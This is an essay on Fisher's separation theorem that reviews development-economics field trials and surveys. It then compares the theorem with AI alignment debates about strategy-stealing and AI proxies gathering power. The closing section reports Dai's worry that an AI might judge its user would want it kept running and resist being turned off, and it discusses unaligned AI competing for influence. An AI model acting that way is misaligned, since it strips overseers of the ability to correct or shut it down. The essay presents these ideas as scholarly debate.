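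De Mel and colleagues conclude that missing credit is a better explanation than missing insurance. Their evidence for credit is fairly good, but their evidence against insurance is weak because the estimates are imprecise. The estimates don't rule out that an owner one standard deviation more cautious than average gains almost twice as much from the prize.

Difficulty borrowing doesn't explain the results for women, who owned about half of the firms. Men's profits rose by 7.4 per cent of the prize each month, while women's did not rise. If women find it harder to borrow, as many people believe, the prize should have helped them more.

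Among makers of bamboo products, the prizes also reduced the profits of winners' neighbours. The government limits how much bamboo people may harvest, and the winners apparently bought up the available supply. De Mel and colleagues found no significant effect on competitors in other industries. A prize may therefore raise an owner's profits less if everyone in her trade receives one.

### Cash and insurance for farmers in northern Ghana

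The Sri Lankan trial offered nobody insurance, so it could test for uninsured risk only indirectly. Karlan, Osei and colleagues (2014) tested for it directly in several experiments in northern Ghana, reported in *Agricultural Decisions after Relaxing Credit and Risk Constraints*. They randomly assigned farmers to receive cash, rainfall insurance, or both. Some farmers got the insurance free and others could buy it. It was index insurance, which pays out according to measured rainfall rather than the farmer's actual losses.

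Many farmers wanted the insurance, and having it led them to invest significantly more in their farms. This is hard to reconcile with separation. A borrowing limit alone would not explain it, because in the table above, insurance leads an owner who is short only of credit to sow less. Insurance also pays nothing before planting, so insured farmers must have found the extra money elsewhere, perhaps in savings kept for a bad year.

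Karlan and colleagues' design can also show how a lack of credit and a lack of insurance interact, because some farmers received both gifts. If farmers lack both, either gift alone may do little. A farmer with cash may keep it in case the rains fail, and one with insurance may have no money to plant more. Comparing the four groups (cash, insurance, both and neither) can distinguish these cases, which a trial of cash alone can't do.

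Index insurance is an imperfect version of the dry-year sacks in the castaways' market. Rain may fall at the weather station and miss the farm, or pests may ruin the crop in a wet year. The farmer must also trust the insurer to pay. A strong response to such a policy despite these flaws is good evidence that risk matters, but a weak response would not show that risk is unimportant.

This result is consistent with the one from Sri Lanka. A farmer can lose most of a year's income in a single drought, while a grocer restocks every few weeks and can cut back if sales are poor. A manager might therefore need to ask a grocer about her access to credit and a farmer how he would survive a dry year.

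### Cash or goods in Accra and Tema

According to the theorem, the best investment plan is the same however the owner pays for it. Fafchamps, McKenzie and colleagues (2013), in *Microenterprise Growth and the Flypaper Effect*, tested a related prediction in Accra and Tema, Ghana. They gave some owners 150 cedis, about $120, in cash. Others chose goods worth the same amount for their businesses, and a research assistant went with them to make the purchase.

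Standard theory predicts that the two gifts will soon have the same effect, even if owners can't borrow. If an owner planned to spend 160 cedis of her own money on stock and receives 150 cedis' worth, she can spend just 10 cedis on stock and use the other 150 for anything else, as if she had received cash. She should invest either gift if she is short of capital and neither if she has enough. Three-quarters of those who received goods chose raw materials or things to sell, and the median firm bought about 160 cedis' worth of materials a month. Most owners could therefore have turned the goods into cash within weeks.

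The sample was 793 firms, about twice as many as in Sri Lanka, and again none had paid employees. Fafchamps and colleagues sorted them into groups of four with similar profits. In each group, one firm got cash, one got goods and two got nothing. The table shows how much the gifts raised monthly profits over the following year. Each range covers estimates from different statistical methods.

| Owners | Gift of cash | Gift of goods |
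|---|---|---|
| Women with higher profits at the start | No significant effect | 77 to 96 cedis |
| Women with lower profits at the start | No significant effect | 2 to 5 cedis, not significant |
| Men | 5 to 29 cedis, very uncertain | 28 to 60 cedis |

For women with larger businesses, the goods would have paid for themselves in about two months, while the cash had no clear effect on profits. This difference was still there three years later. The published version, Fafchamps and colleagues (2014), also reports that the two gifts had different effects for these women and that neither raised profits for women with subsistence businesses. For men, the data don't show whether cash and goods had different effects. By one method, the effect of the cash on a man's monthly profit could have been anywhere from a 27-cedi decrease to a 37-cedi increase.

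Much of the women's cash seems to have gone to their households. Women who received it reported spending about 120 cedis more per quarter than women who received nothing. That figure can't be right, since at that rate the money would have run out in four months. A few very large reports inflate it, but capping the highest 5 per cent still leaves a difference of 76 cedis. Women who received cash also gave about 8 cedis more per quarter to people outside the household.

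Fafchamps and colleagues call this a flypaper effect, because the money sticks where it lands. In a simple version of their model, a firm's capital next period is

$$k_{\text{next}} = k + E + (1-a)(\pi + M) - b,$$

where $k$ is its capital now, $E$ a gift of goods, $\pi$ its profit and $M$ a gift of cash. The household takes a fraction $a$ of any cash that comes in, plus a fixed amount $b$, but leaves the stock alone. If $a$ is 0.6, a gift of 150 cedis in goods adds 150 to the firm's capital, and the same gift in cash adds only 60.

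Cash might go to the household because relatives ask for it or because the owner can't resist spending it. Owners who reported many requests for money didn't respond to the gifts significantly differently from other owners. There was some evidence that cash did more for owners with greater self-control, while goods worked about equally well regardless of self-control. Fafchamps and colleagues therefore lean towards self-control as the explanation, though they call the evidence suggestive. Three women turned down the grant, saying their husbands wouldn't let them accept it, so external pressure clearly affected a few of them.

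Impatience alone would not produce this result. An impatient owner wants a smaller business, but should still treat 150 cedis of stock like 150 cedis of cash if she can easily exchange the two. The owners who did better with goods had trouble carrying out a plan that would have made them richer. This problem is different from a missing market, and a better bank might not solve it. A manager would have to know both what an owner wants and what she is likely to do with money.

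The results for women with the smallest businesses are harder to interpret. Cash didn't change their profits, as separation predicts, but neither did goods raise them, so perhaps these businesses had no good use for more capital. Women's businesses in Sri Lanka were of similar size, and their profits didn't rise either. When a gift has no effect, the owner may already have made every investment worth making, or she may have spent the money under pressure. The trial may also have been too small to detect a change. In Sri Lanka, for example, cash appeared to raise profits more than goods, but the margin of error was so wide that goods could have been twice as effective.

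### Richer owners and larger firms

All three trials studied people with little access to credit or insurance. Only 3 per cent of owners in the Sri Lankan sample had a business bank account, and only 10 per cent of the Ghanaian shopkeepers had ever had a formal loan. The researchers who worked with shops and workshops deliberately chose very small firms, because a grant of $100 or $200 would hardly affect a larger one. McKenzie and Woodruff had also run a smaller trial in Mexico among firms with less than $900 of capital. De Mel and colleagues report that its estimated returns were 250 to 360 per cent a year.

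These results show that a manager who assumed frictionless markets for owners who can't borrow or insure would often choose the wrong investment. They don't refute Fisher's theorem, which doesn't apply to such owners. Testing whether separation holds when its conditions are roughly met would require similar but much larger gifts to owners with good credit and plenty of savings.

The Sri Lankan data hint at what such a trial might find. For a household with average possessions, the prize raised monthly profits by 5.3 per cent of its value. For a household one standard deviation richer, the estimates imply a gain of about 1.4 per cent a month, or 17 per cent a year, which is within the range that lenders charged. This figure is rough because it has a large margin of error and assumes that the gain falls steadily as wealth rises. But it fits the model with a borrowing limit, in which the limit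 stops affecting how much an owner sows once she is rich enough.

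## Field data on farms, private firms and shareholders

The researchers in Sri Lanka and Ghana ran randomized experiments with owners. Other economists have looked for separation in surveys and company accounts. These data are weaker evidence about causes because nothing was randomly assigned, but they cover many more owners, including wealthy ones and shareholders in large companies.

### The test for farms

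If everyone can buy and sell labour at one wage, the size of a family doesn't affect how much work its farm should get. An economist can therefore test separation by comparing the size of each family with the total work on its land, including the work of hired hands. A simple version of the test estimates

$$\ln L = \alpha + \beta \ln N + \text{controls},$$

where $L$ is the number of days' work on the farm, $N$ is the number of adults in the family, and the controls include the farm's land and local prices. If separation holds, $\beta$ is zero. For the earlier pair of families, who can work 9 days and 36, $\beta$ is one if they have no labour market. With the costs of supervision and travel, their fields get 16 and 36 days' work, so $\beta$ is about 0.58.

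Some economists also count family members by age and sex, since three grown sons can do more farm work than three toddlers.

A farm can pass this test even if some markets are missing, because families find substitutes such as sharecropping or loans from relatives. It can also fail when markets work perfectly. For example, good soil may support a larger family and also make extra work more productive, so family size and farm work rise together although neither causes the other.

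### Two verdicts from Java

Benjamin (1992), in *Household Composition, Labor Markets, and Labor Demand*, applied the test to farms in rural Java and could not reject separation. His article was very influential, and many economists continued to treat farm families as if they had complete markets.

LaFave and Thomas (2016), in *Farms, Families, and Markets*, repeated the test with new data from Central Java and firmly rejected separation. Their survey followed 4,452 farm households through eleven rounds of interviews between 2002 and 2007. The average farm used 72 days of work in four months, and the family did three-quarters of it. Nine farms in ten hired workers, so labour was easy to trade. Yet when a family gained a man of working age, its farm used about 10 to 18 more days of work every four months.

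Because LaFave and Thomas observed each farm many times, they could compare it with itself in other seasons. Soil quality and the farmer's skill hardly change over five years, so they can't explain why a farm uses more labour after the family grows. A good season could still explain it, if it creates more work and also brings a son home from the city. To rule this out, LaFave and Thomas looked separately at households in which nobody was born, died or moved during the study, about a third of the total. The make-up of these families changed only because their members grew older, for example when a boy of 19 turned 20, and the harvest has no effect on that. Family make-up still predicted how much labour these farms used.

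The reason for the failure is less clear. A common explanation is that hired workers need supervision, which makes them poor substitutes for relatives. Weeding in a flooded paddy is hard to supervise and harvesting is much easier, so if this explanation is right, family make-up should matter less for harvest work. But LaFave and Thomas found in a 2014 draft that family make-up predicted labour for both kinds of task.

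FORRT's *Farms, Families, and Markets*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two cases in which other researchers re-ran the calculations with the original data and code. In one, the team reproduced all five claims it examined. This makes a computing error unlikely, though re-running the calculations can't reveal a flaw in the survey itself.

### Why the verdict changed

LaFave and Thomas also rejected separation when they ignored the repeated interviews and described families as Benjamin had, so following the same farms over time doesn't explain the change. Worsening labour markets in Java are also an unlikely explanation, because farms had come to hire more workers since 1980.

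LaFave and Thomas blame the way the older survey measured family labour. Benjamin used a 1980 survey in which household heads recalled how many days unpaid workers had spent on each task over the past year. Their answers imply that the average rice farm used 78 days of hired labour and only 26 days of family labour, or about one day a fortnight from the whole family. In another part of the same survey, people reported their hours for the past week, and those answers suggest 200 to 250 days a year in family businesses, most of which were probably farms. Gillian Hart, who followed rice farmers in Central Java in the 1970s, estimated 202 days.

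An undercount like this can hide a failure of separation, because small families hire more help. In the example with supervision and travel costs, the small family does 9 days' work and hires 7, while the large family does all 36 itself. If a survey recorded every hired day but only 26 per cent of family days, both farms would appear to use 9.3 days. An economist would then find no link between family size and farm work, even though the large family's farm used more than twice as much labour.

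LaFave and Thomas scaled down family labor in their own data to match Benjamin's average and repeated his test, comparing each farm with itself over time. They could no longer reject separation. But they rejected it again when they dropped the comparison over time, which Benjamin could not have made with a single survey, or when they described families in more detail. The undercount is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for Benjamin's result. LaFave and Thomas could not test it directly because they could not find the original 1980 farm records.

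The newer result deserves more weight in any case, because it rests on interviews with each family member about recent work. Its estimates of hired labour are also consistent. Farmers in the area reported hiring about 69,700 days of work in the four months before the first interviews, and workers reported selling almost exactly the same amount.

### Farms in Africa

Dillon and Barrett (2017), in *Agricultural factor markets in Sub-Saharan Africa*, tested for separation using nationally representative surveys from five countries and rejected it in all five.

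| Country | Farm households that hire workers | Share of farm work that hired workers do | Estimated $\beta$ | Extra farm work if the number of adults doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 30% | 17% | 0.62 | 53% |
| Malawi | 40% | 9% | 0.67 | 59% |
| Niger | 49% | 10% | 0.75 | 68% |
| Tanzania | 30% | 9% | 0.62 | 53% |
| Uganda | 45% | 10% | 0.32 | 24% |

Farm households in Niger are the most likely to hire workers, yet family size matters most there. A manager would therefore be wrong to conclude from her neighbours' hiring that she could ignore the size of the family. Dillon and Barrett conclude that the main problem is how badly markets work, not a lack of them.

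They found that the failures were mostly no worse in some groups than in others, although they had expected differences. Living far from a road or a large town made little difference. Households that spent more than the median also failed the test in every country. The estimates for them were somewhat lower in Ethiopia and Tanzania, but about the same or slightly higher elsewhere.

Dillon and Barrett used data from one season per country, so they couldn't compare the same farm across seasons, and differences between farms may inflate their estimates. In the Javanese data, making that comparison lowered the estimated effect of an extra man of working age by roughly a quarter. Even a much larger correction would leave the African estimates well above zero.

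The test can't identify which markets fail. A single missing market need not affect production, as in the example where families rent land because they can't hire labour. Dillon and Barrett therefore read a rejection as evidence that at least two markets work badly, and labour need not be one of them.

### Irrigation in Rwanda

*Factor Market Failures and the Adoption of Irrigation in Rwanda* (Jones, Kondylis and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to identifying the cause. It uses a geographical boundary to compare otherwise similar plots with and without access to free irrigation water. Irrigating raised profits by 43 to 62 per cent, but farmers with access irrigated only 30 per cent of their plots because of the labour it took.

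A low rate of irrigation can be consistent with separation if some plots don't repay the labour at the market wage. The stronger evidence against separation is that farmers who irrigated one plot irrigated less on their others. If a farmer could hire all the workers she wanted at one wage, whether a plot was worth irrigating wouldn't depend on what she did with her other plots. But if she depends on her family's labour, each day spent on one plot leaves one day less for the others.

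The effect was strongest in small households, which have fewer workers, and in wealthy ones. The result for wealthy households is more surprising, because they should find it easier to pay wages and buy seed. It suggests that a lack of credit isn't the main problem. Wealthier families may value their rest more, so a day's work is a greater sacrifice for them when they can't easily find someone else to do it.

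### Larger farms

Some evidence suggests that separation holds better on larger farms. In *Farm Profits, Prices and Household Behavior*, LaFave, Peet and Thomas tested it in rural Indonesia by looking at what families consume instead of how they farm. If separation holds, a rise in the price of fertiliser affects a family's consumption only by reducing the farm's profit, so the family should respond as it would to any other loss of the same size. LaFave and colleagues rejected separation for small farmers but not for larger ones.

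*Smallholders, Market Failures, and Agricultural Production* reports the same pattern in India and offers a reason for it. Large farms have to hire workers, so another day's work costs them the market wage. Small farms often have more family labour than they need and can't find enough paid work for the rest. When crop prices changed during the season, smallholders moved less labour between activities than larger farmers did. They could have earned almost 9 per cent more revenue if they had responded as the larger farmers did.

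In the earlier example with supervision and travel costs, every family that hires at 2.5 sacks a day gives its field 16 days' work, however large the family is. A manager who knew that an owner would be hiring could therefore decide how much work to give the field without knowing anything about the owner's family. The manager couldn't do this for a family that neither hires nor sells labour, because no market price measures what that family's time is worth.

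Failing to reject separation can be weak evidence that it holds, however. In their 2014 draft, LaFave and Thomas could not reject separation for the 15 per cent of households with the highest spending per person. But the estimated effects of men and women aged 35 to 49 were almost as large in this group as in the middle of the distribution, and the group was small enough that the test could easily have missed a real effect. LaFave and Thomas did reject separation for families with larger plots, though farms in that district average only about half an acre.

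Labour markets may also improve with time. In *Farmer Family Firms and Missing Markets*, Kee-Tui, Josephson and Michler studied rice farmers in the Philippines between 1970 and 2016. They found that markets were incomplete, but they argue that repeated tests can show a particular market becoming complete.

### Managers who own a large part of the firm

Finance textbooks recommend the theorem for large listed companies. Shareholders in such a company can spread their money over many companies, so good and bad luck tend to cancel out. They should therefore want the company to ignore risks that affect only that company. Managers who own many of its shares may feel differently, because much of their wealth is in one place and they can't bet against their own company to protect themselves.

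Panousi and Papanikolaou (2012), in *Investment, Idiosyncratic Risk, and Ownership*, model this conflict in a way that fits the castaways' fields. Suppose shareholders own parts of many fields. Each field yields $20\sqrt{I}$ sacks on average, but with good or bad luck of its own, and the interest rate is 25 per cent. The shareholders want the manager of each field to sow 64 sacks. If she owns a fraction $\lambda$ of the field and can't sell or insure it, she prefers to sow

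$$I = \left(\frac{20}{2.5 + \lambda A \sigma^2}\right)^2,$$

where $A$ measures how much she dislikes risk and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the field's luck. The table assumes that $A\sigma^2$ is normally 5.

| Manager's share of the field | Sows at normal risk | Sows if the variance doubles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 sacks | 64 sacks |
| 1% | 61.5 sacks | 59.2 sacks |
| 10% | 44.4 sacks | 32.7 sacks |

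The shareholders agree with each other throughout. The amount of seed depends on preferences only because the manager follows her own, so this is partly a failure of the assumption that the manager does as she is told. But any owner who couldn't sell or insure her share would make the same choice for herself.

Panousi and Papanikolaou tested whether managers behave like this, using data on listed American companies from 1970 to 2005, excluding banks, utilities and government-regulated industries. They measured each company's own risk by how much its share price moved in ways that the market and its industry didn't explain. When that risk rose by one standard deviation, the company's investment the next year fell by 1 to 1.75 per cent of its capital, compared with average investment of about 10 per cent of capital.

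Panousi and Papanikolaou then sorted companies by how much of the stock their officers owned, using data from 1986 onwards. In the top fifth, where the median stake was 17.4 per cent, the same rise in risk reduced investment by 1.5 to 2 per cent of capital. In the bottom fifth, where the median stake was 0.06 per cent, it reduced investment by at most 0.4 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

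The effect of risk on investment also depended on how companies paid and supervised their managers. Stock options gain value when the share price rises but can't fall below zero, so they make risk more attractive to a manager. Risk reduced investment only at companies whose managers had little to gain from volatility through their options. Managers' large stakes mattered only where institutional investors, such as pension funds, held few of the shares. Panousi and Papanikolaou think institutions monitor managers more closely than small shareholders do.

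These stakes were not assigned at random. Companies whose managers own a lot tend to be smaller, faster-growing and less able to raise money, which could also make them cut investment when risk rises. Panousi and Papanikolaou found the same pattern among companies of similar size and access to finance. They also used the fact that companies with only a few customers have riskier sales, and again found that higher risk went with lower investment. This test only partly addresses the problem, because losing a big customer could reduce investment even if the managers owned no shares.

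Panousi and Papanikolaou report that during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, companies whose managers held large stakes cut investment by 8 per cent of their capital, compared with 2 per cent at other companies. But the data behind their charts show that risk also rose much more at the companies with large stakes, by about 47 per cent in 2009 compared with 5 per cent at the others. Some of the gap in investment cuts may therefore reflect a bigger shock rather than more cautious managers.

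### Unlisted firms and shareholders' other aims

Every company in this study is listed on an exchange. The sole owner of an unlisted firm may have even more of her wealth tied up in it, and she can't sell a few shares to reduce her risk. Her tastes and circumstances should therefore affect investment more than those of a listed company's shareholders. But managers of listed companies may turn down projects that pay off late because they worry about next quarter's share price. A simple comparison of how much listed and unlisted firms invest would mix these two effects with any difference in their access to capital.

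Company accounts also can't show whether shareholders would give up profit for ethical reasons, as Hart and Zingales argue many would. Someone who buys a fund that leaves out oil companies may object to oil, or she may expect oil shares to do badly. To measure how much she cares, a researcher has to see her choose when the ethical option costs her a known amount. In Hart and Zingales's model, a shareholder who votes for the clean way of working cares enough about the damage to give up the extra profit, but a vote for the dirty way is harder to interpret, because she may care about the damage but not quite enough to give up that profit.

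### Comparison with the trials

In both the field data and the trials, when owners are short of credit, insurance or labour, how much they invest or work depends on their circumstances as well as on what the business could earn. Farmers in northern Ghana, for example, invested more when they had rainfall insurance, and American executives with large stakes in their companies invested less when those companies became riskier. The executives are presumably much richer than the farmers, but they too have a risk they can't pass on.

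The results on wealth seem to conflict. In Sri Lanka, owners from richer households gained less from the prizes, as expected if they already had enough capital. In Rwanda, wealthier households used irrigation less efficiently. The missing market was probably credit in Sri Lanka and labor in Rwanda. A rich owner can use her own money instead of a loan, but she may still be unable to hire workers, and her wealth may make her less willing to do the work herself. A manager therefore can't assume that separation holds just because the owner is rich.

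The two methods can also give different answers about the same place. According to Dillon and Barrett, a lack of crop insurance alone doesn't make a farm fail the family-size test. If farmers in a village all planted too little for fear of drought, the village could still pass, as long as large and small families held back equally. A trial that gave them insurance would reveal the problem, but it would provide little evidence about villages with different weather or crops, which a national survey can cover.

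Separation seems to come closest to holding on larger farms that hire workers and at listed companies whose managers own few shares. In both cases, the people who bear the costs and risks of an investment can trade them at a market price. But the evidence covers only part of the theorem. The farm tests cover only the effects of family size or input prices, and the company data show only that managers with small stakes respond little to their company's own risk. Managers could respond this way even if shareholders disagreed about pollution, wages or how soon they wanted their money.

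## The case for letting an AI gather resources before it knows its owner's goals

Fisher's landowner can leave the choice of crop to a manager because more money helps with almost anything he may later want. Some AI alignment researchers make a similar argument about power. In *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*, Jessica Taylor describes gaining power as a convergent instrumental subgoal, something worth pursuing for almost any end. Her simplest example is gaining money.

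Taylor expects whoever holds power when space settlement begins to get a roughly equal share of the universe's resources, unless a disaster has made settlement impossible for everyone. If AI systems gain power for people as effectively as other AI systems gain it for themselves, people will keep most of it and can work out later what to do with it.

Letting an AI gather resources before it knows its owner's goals would make alignment easier, since nobody would first have to teach it what humans ultimately value. Taylor quotes Christiano's view that solving the problem for shared subgoals alone would be good news, because Christiano expects most catastrophes to come from AI systems failing to pursue those subgoals on our behalf.

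### Copying the competition

An AI with aims that nobody intended seems to have an advantage over an AI that works for people, because it can pursue one definite goal while the other has to keep options open for users who haven't decided what they want. Christiano considers a world in which unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of resources and humans control 99 per cent. He would like at least 99 per cent of the universe's resources to end up serving human purposes, on average.

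His argument relies on what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption. He assumes that if an unaligned AI can use a strategy to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans can use a matching strategy to gain a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence means resources and power that the group can decide how to use later.

The easiest case is making money. If an unaligned AI could get rich by following some business plan, an aligned AI could follow the same plan and put the profits in its user's bank account. Christiano thinks this is true of most ways of gathering resources. Although he calls this "strategy-stealing", the aligned AI finds the plan by the same method the unaligned AI would have used, so it doesn't have to watch a rival and copy it.

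In *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, Taylor proved a theorem that supports the argument. In her model, players compete for shares of a fixed total, the rules treat every player alike, and there is an important fact about the world that nobody knows. Suppose humans control 90 of 100 players and an unaligned AI controls the other ten. The humans form nine groups of ten, and each group independently follows the AI's strategy. All ten groups then play the same strategy under the same rules, so each expects a tenth of the total, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be, and the humans together expect nine-tenths.

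For any whole number $k$ greater than one, a coalition with at least $(k-1)/k$ of the players can expect at least $(k-1)/k$ of the total. A commenter observed that this guarantee can't be strengthened. For example, in some games a coalition with just under two-thirds of the players can't get more than half.

The theorem has two limits. First, the coalition has to know the other side's strategy and be able to use it. A plan to mine local land is no use to someone who lives elsewhere, so Taylor suggests copying the way the rival turns its circumstances into a plan, but does not say how to identify it. Second, the guarantee covers only coalitions with at least half of the players. In one of her example games, any majority can take almost everything, so a minority has no guarantee. Fisher's theorem, by contrast, applies to each owner separately, however small.

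Christiano similarly argues that people can gain influence by working mainly with others who share their values, but that this helps a large group more than a small one. He concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough to act on while studying how it might fail. He lists eleven possible failures and considers an inability to align AI the most important. In a poll attached to the essay, 18 of 23 respondents gave less than a 50 per cent chance that the assumption is a good enough approximation. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent his readers as a whole.

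### Matching the parts

Christiano suggests that an AI trying to give its user what she wants could first get into a good position to influence the world, and ask her later. This proposal has the same two steps as Fisher's theorem, in which Crusoe first makes his wealth as large as possible and then decides how to spend it.

| Fisher's theorem | The AI proposal | How well they correspond |
|---|---|---|
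| A firm, run by a manager | An AI proxy | Well: both invest on someone else's behalf |
| The firm's owner | The person or group the AI works for | Fairly well, though the owner already has tastes and the person may still be forming hers |
| Present value | Flexible influence | Well for money and anything with a market price, poorly for things like reputation or political control |
| The capital market | Later conversion of resources into what people want | Partly: money will buy many things, but nobody knows on what terms people can turn influence into what they eventually want |

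The analogy is strongest in the first two rows. In both cases, someone has to invest now for a person whose wishes are unknown.

In the Fisher separation theorem, the manager can compare any two plans by their present value, but the proposal's notion of flexible influence provides no such single number. Suppose an AI proxy could get its user either $3 million or $2 million and a seat on the city council. If council seats sold for $500,000, the first plan would be better for any user, because she could buy a seat and have $2.5 million left. Since seats can't legally be sold, the right choice depends on how much money a seat is worth to her. The proxy can choose without knowing her preferences only when one plan gives her at least as much of everything as the other.

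In Fisher's theorem, the capital market guarantees that Crusoe can turn what he has into what he wants, because he knows how many sacks he can have this year for each one he gives up next year. The AI proposal has no similar guarantee, so it has to assume that the influence people gain will get them most of what they want. Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, pointed out in a comment on Christiano's essay that people use the name "strategy-stealing assumption" both for this claim and for the claim that people can gain as much flexible influence as an unaligned AI.

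The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described the same division of work in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* He separates labour, the values that direct it and the things that people value. When parents hire a security guard, for example, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' care for their children directs it, and the children are what they value. In a world with advanced AI, everyone might have an AI assistant that earned money, defended its owner and came back with resources. The owner would then use those resources for whatever she valued, even if her own labour was no longer useful.

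Carlsmith finds this picture strange and doubts many of its details, but thinks something in it is worth examining. He compares a utilitarian with an AI that only wants paperclips. If the strategy-stealing assumption holds, they can compete in exactly the same way until the end, when one produces happiness and the other paperclips. Much of his talk is about rivals for which the assumption fails, such as those that want only to grow and consume.

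### Solar panels for a green or blue sun

Some kinds of power are more useful than others for certain purposes. Taylor illustrates this with a sun that will turn either green or blue in ten years. People disagree about which color it will be, and evidence is unlikely to settle the question. Some solar panels absorb only green light and others only blue, so an AI that buys panels for its user seems to need to know which color she expects.

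Taylor proposes that an AI which can't find out should buy the two kinds of panel in the same proportions as everyone else. Suppose people buy 1,000 panels, 600 green and 400 blue. If the user can afford ten, the AI should buy six green ones and four blue ones. She will then have 1 per cent of the world's solar energy whatever happens. The table compares this with what she would have if she bet on green while everyone else's purchases stayed the same.

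| Her ten panels | Her share of the energy if the sun turns green | Her share if it turns blue |
|---|---|---|
| 6 green, 4 blue | 1% | 1% |
| 8 green, 2 blue | 1.33% | 0.50% |
| 10 green | 1.66% | None |

An investor who holds the market portfolio follows much the same rule. If she buys 1 per cent of every company's shares, she gets 1 per cent of all their profits, whichever companies do well. She doesn't need to make her own forecasts because she relies on other investors' forecasts, which share prices already reflect.

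Both rules protect a person's share of the total, but not the total itself. The user has six working panels under a green sun and only four under a blue one. If everyone else had bought almost only green panels and the sun turned blue, she would still have 1 per cent of the energy, but there would be very little of it.

A user with firm beliefs loses something by following the matching rule. Suppose she is 80 per cent sure that the sun will turn green. Ten green panels would give her an expected share of about 1.3 per cent instead of 1 per cent, but she could end up with nothing. If she dislikes risk as much as the castaways do, she would prefer about eight green and two blue, which for her is roughly as good as having eleven panels under the matching rule instead of ten. If she thinks green has a 60 per cent chance, she gains almost nothing by departing from the rule, because the market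 is already split in that ratio. Taylor admits that the rule is worse than acting on a user's definite beliefs, but argues that at least it doesn't reduce her relative power.

Beliefs and preferences have the same effect on which panels to buy. Someone who thinks both colours are equally likely but has far more use for energy under a green sun should also buy more green panels.

Fisher's theorem gives a different solution to this problem. Suppose both kinds of panel cost the same, and people can trade energy in advance, to be delivered only if the sun turns a particular colour. If people are buying both kinds, the two must be worth the same, or everyone would buy the more valuable one. Any ten panels would then have the same present value, so the AI could buy any mix and the user could trade for the energy she wanted. The matching rule is therefore most useful when she can't make that trade,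 as when the rice grower couldn't insure against a dry year. The AI then uses information about what other people are buying in place of the missing prices.

The AI also has to decide whom to match. Taylor suggests estimating what kinds of power a particular unaligned AI would seek and gathering the same kinds for the user. If that rival spent the same budget on nine green panels and one blue, the user's AI would do so too. The user would then have as much energy as the rival whichever colour the sun turned, but her share of all the energy would be about 1.5 per cent if the sun turned green and 0.25 per cent if it turned blue.

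Taylor extends the matching rule to patience, and to which parts of the universe are best to settle. If rivals invest half of their wealth each year, an AI could invest half of its user's. The rule then decides how much to save, which Fisher's theorem leaves to the owner, but it ignores how patient she is. The impatient castaway, who wants to eat four-fifths of her wealth this year, could eat only half.

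### The dispute about short-term wishes

Christiano's argument requires an AI to respect its user's short-term wishes, so that she can correct it, while keeping up with rivals that plan far ahead. Dai's main objection is that these requirements are incompatible. If the user's wishes are mistaken, an AI that respects them will fall behind. For example, she may not understand a rival's subtle plan and so never approve of copying it.

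Christiano replied that he meant broader wishes, something like an owner's instruction to make money and keep her in control of it, rather than an instruction to start a car company because she had heard that they were profitable. Dai answered that Christiano's earlier writing had used much narrower examples, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday or fixing a bug without adding new ones. Dai suspected that the phrase "short-term preferences" was too vague, and that it let Christiano rely on narrow wishes when arguing that an AI would be safe and on broad ones when arguing that it would be competitive.

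Christiano said that the narrow examples described systems used to train the AI. Those systems aren't supposed to be more capable than their overseers. The AI that people actually used would learn from a smarter one, which would know as much as any rival about which resources were valuable. He also said he meant preferences on reflection, which are roughly what the user would want if she had thought the matter through, rather than what she would say if asked now. The AI could therefore buy something whose value she doesn't currently see, as long as she would want it on reflection.

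This reply deals with the narrow wishes, but it makes the AI harder to control. Dai pointed out that an AI might decide, rightly or wrongly, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running, and then resist when she tried to turn it off. Christiano accepted that a person's considered preferences might not favour an AI that she could correct, but suggested that it may be safer to make AI systems accept correction anyway.

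The reply also weakens the resemblance to Fisher's theorem. The landowner's manager can rely on the market price and doesn't have to predict what the landowner would think after long reflection. An AI that follows its user's preferences on reflection has to know a great deal about her. Christiano does offer a fallback that is closer to separation. He argues that even if the AI understood nothing about the user, it should do at least as well as it would by looking for a strategy that helps with many different long-term goals.

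Dai doubted that this would be enough, and gave the example of a chess game against a superhuman AI. He might know that his opponent was gaining better positions, but knowing this wouldn't help him gain them. He could keep up only by handing every move to an AI of his own that played directly to win, ignoring his ideas about how to play. Christiano had already written that he would have little time to continue, and the exchange ends without his answer to this example.

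Chess players do have something like prices. Beginners learn that a rook is worth five pawns and a knight three, which is a good guide in most positions. But a strong player will give up a rook to force checkmate, so an AI that only collected valuable pieces would lose to one that played to win. Dai's player can avoid this by telling his AI to win, because everyone knows the aim of chess, but a person who hasn't worked out her long-term goals can't give her AI a similar instruction.

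It is unclear how often an AI proxy would be in this position. An AI that runs a shop can sell its goods for money, as the landowner does, and its user can spend the money on anything. An AI that competes for control of an industry or a government may be more like the chess player, because what it should give up, and when, depends on its ultimate goal.

### AI that is better at serving some aims than others

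The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger is concerned that an AI might be much better at pursuing some of its user's aims than others. In *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (2019), he calls a way of pursuing goals value-neutral if it doesn't systematically favour some aims over others. If people with different aims all get the same value-neutral AI, the balance of resources among those aims should stay the same.

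He proposes to measure this by calculating how much the AI advances each aim compared with doing nothing, then taking the standard deviation of those amounts. If the AI adds 10 units of value for one user and 2 for another, the standard deviation is 4. If it adds 6 for each, the standard deviation is zero.

This makes it hard to compare easy aims with difficult ones, so Hubinger uses a different scale in *operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* (2020). Imagine ranking all possible plans by how well they serve an aim. If the AI does as well as a random choice from the best fraction $q$ of plans, its optimization power for that aim is

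$$-\log_2 q.$$

An AI that does as well as a random choice from the best 1/1,024 of plans for making money has a power of 10 for that aim. If it only matches a random choice from the best eighth of plans for improving the world, its power there is 3. Hubinger wants these scores to be nearly equal for all the aims people might want an AI to serve.

His example is an AI that always tries to do what Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, tells it. Pichai presumably wants Google to make money, but he also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in a good state. Profit is easier to measure, so the AI may be much better at pursuing it. Pichai might then give the AI a lot of power to make money, without realizing that his other aims will suffer in the long run. Even if he realized this, competition from companies with similar systems might leave him little choice.

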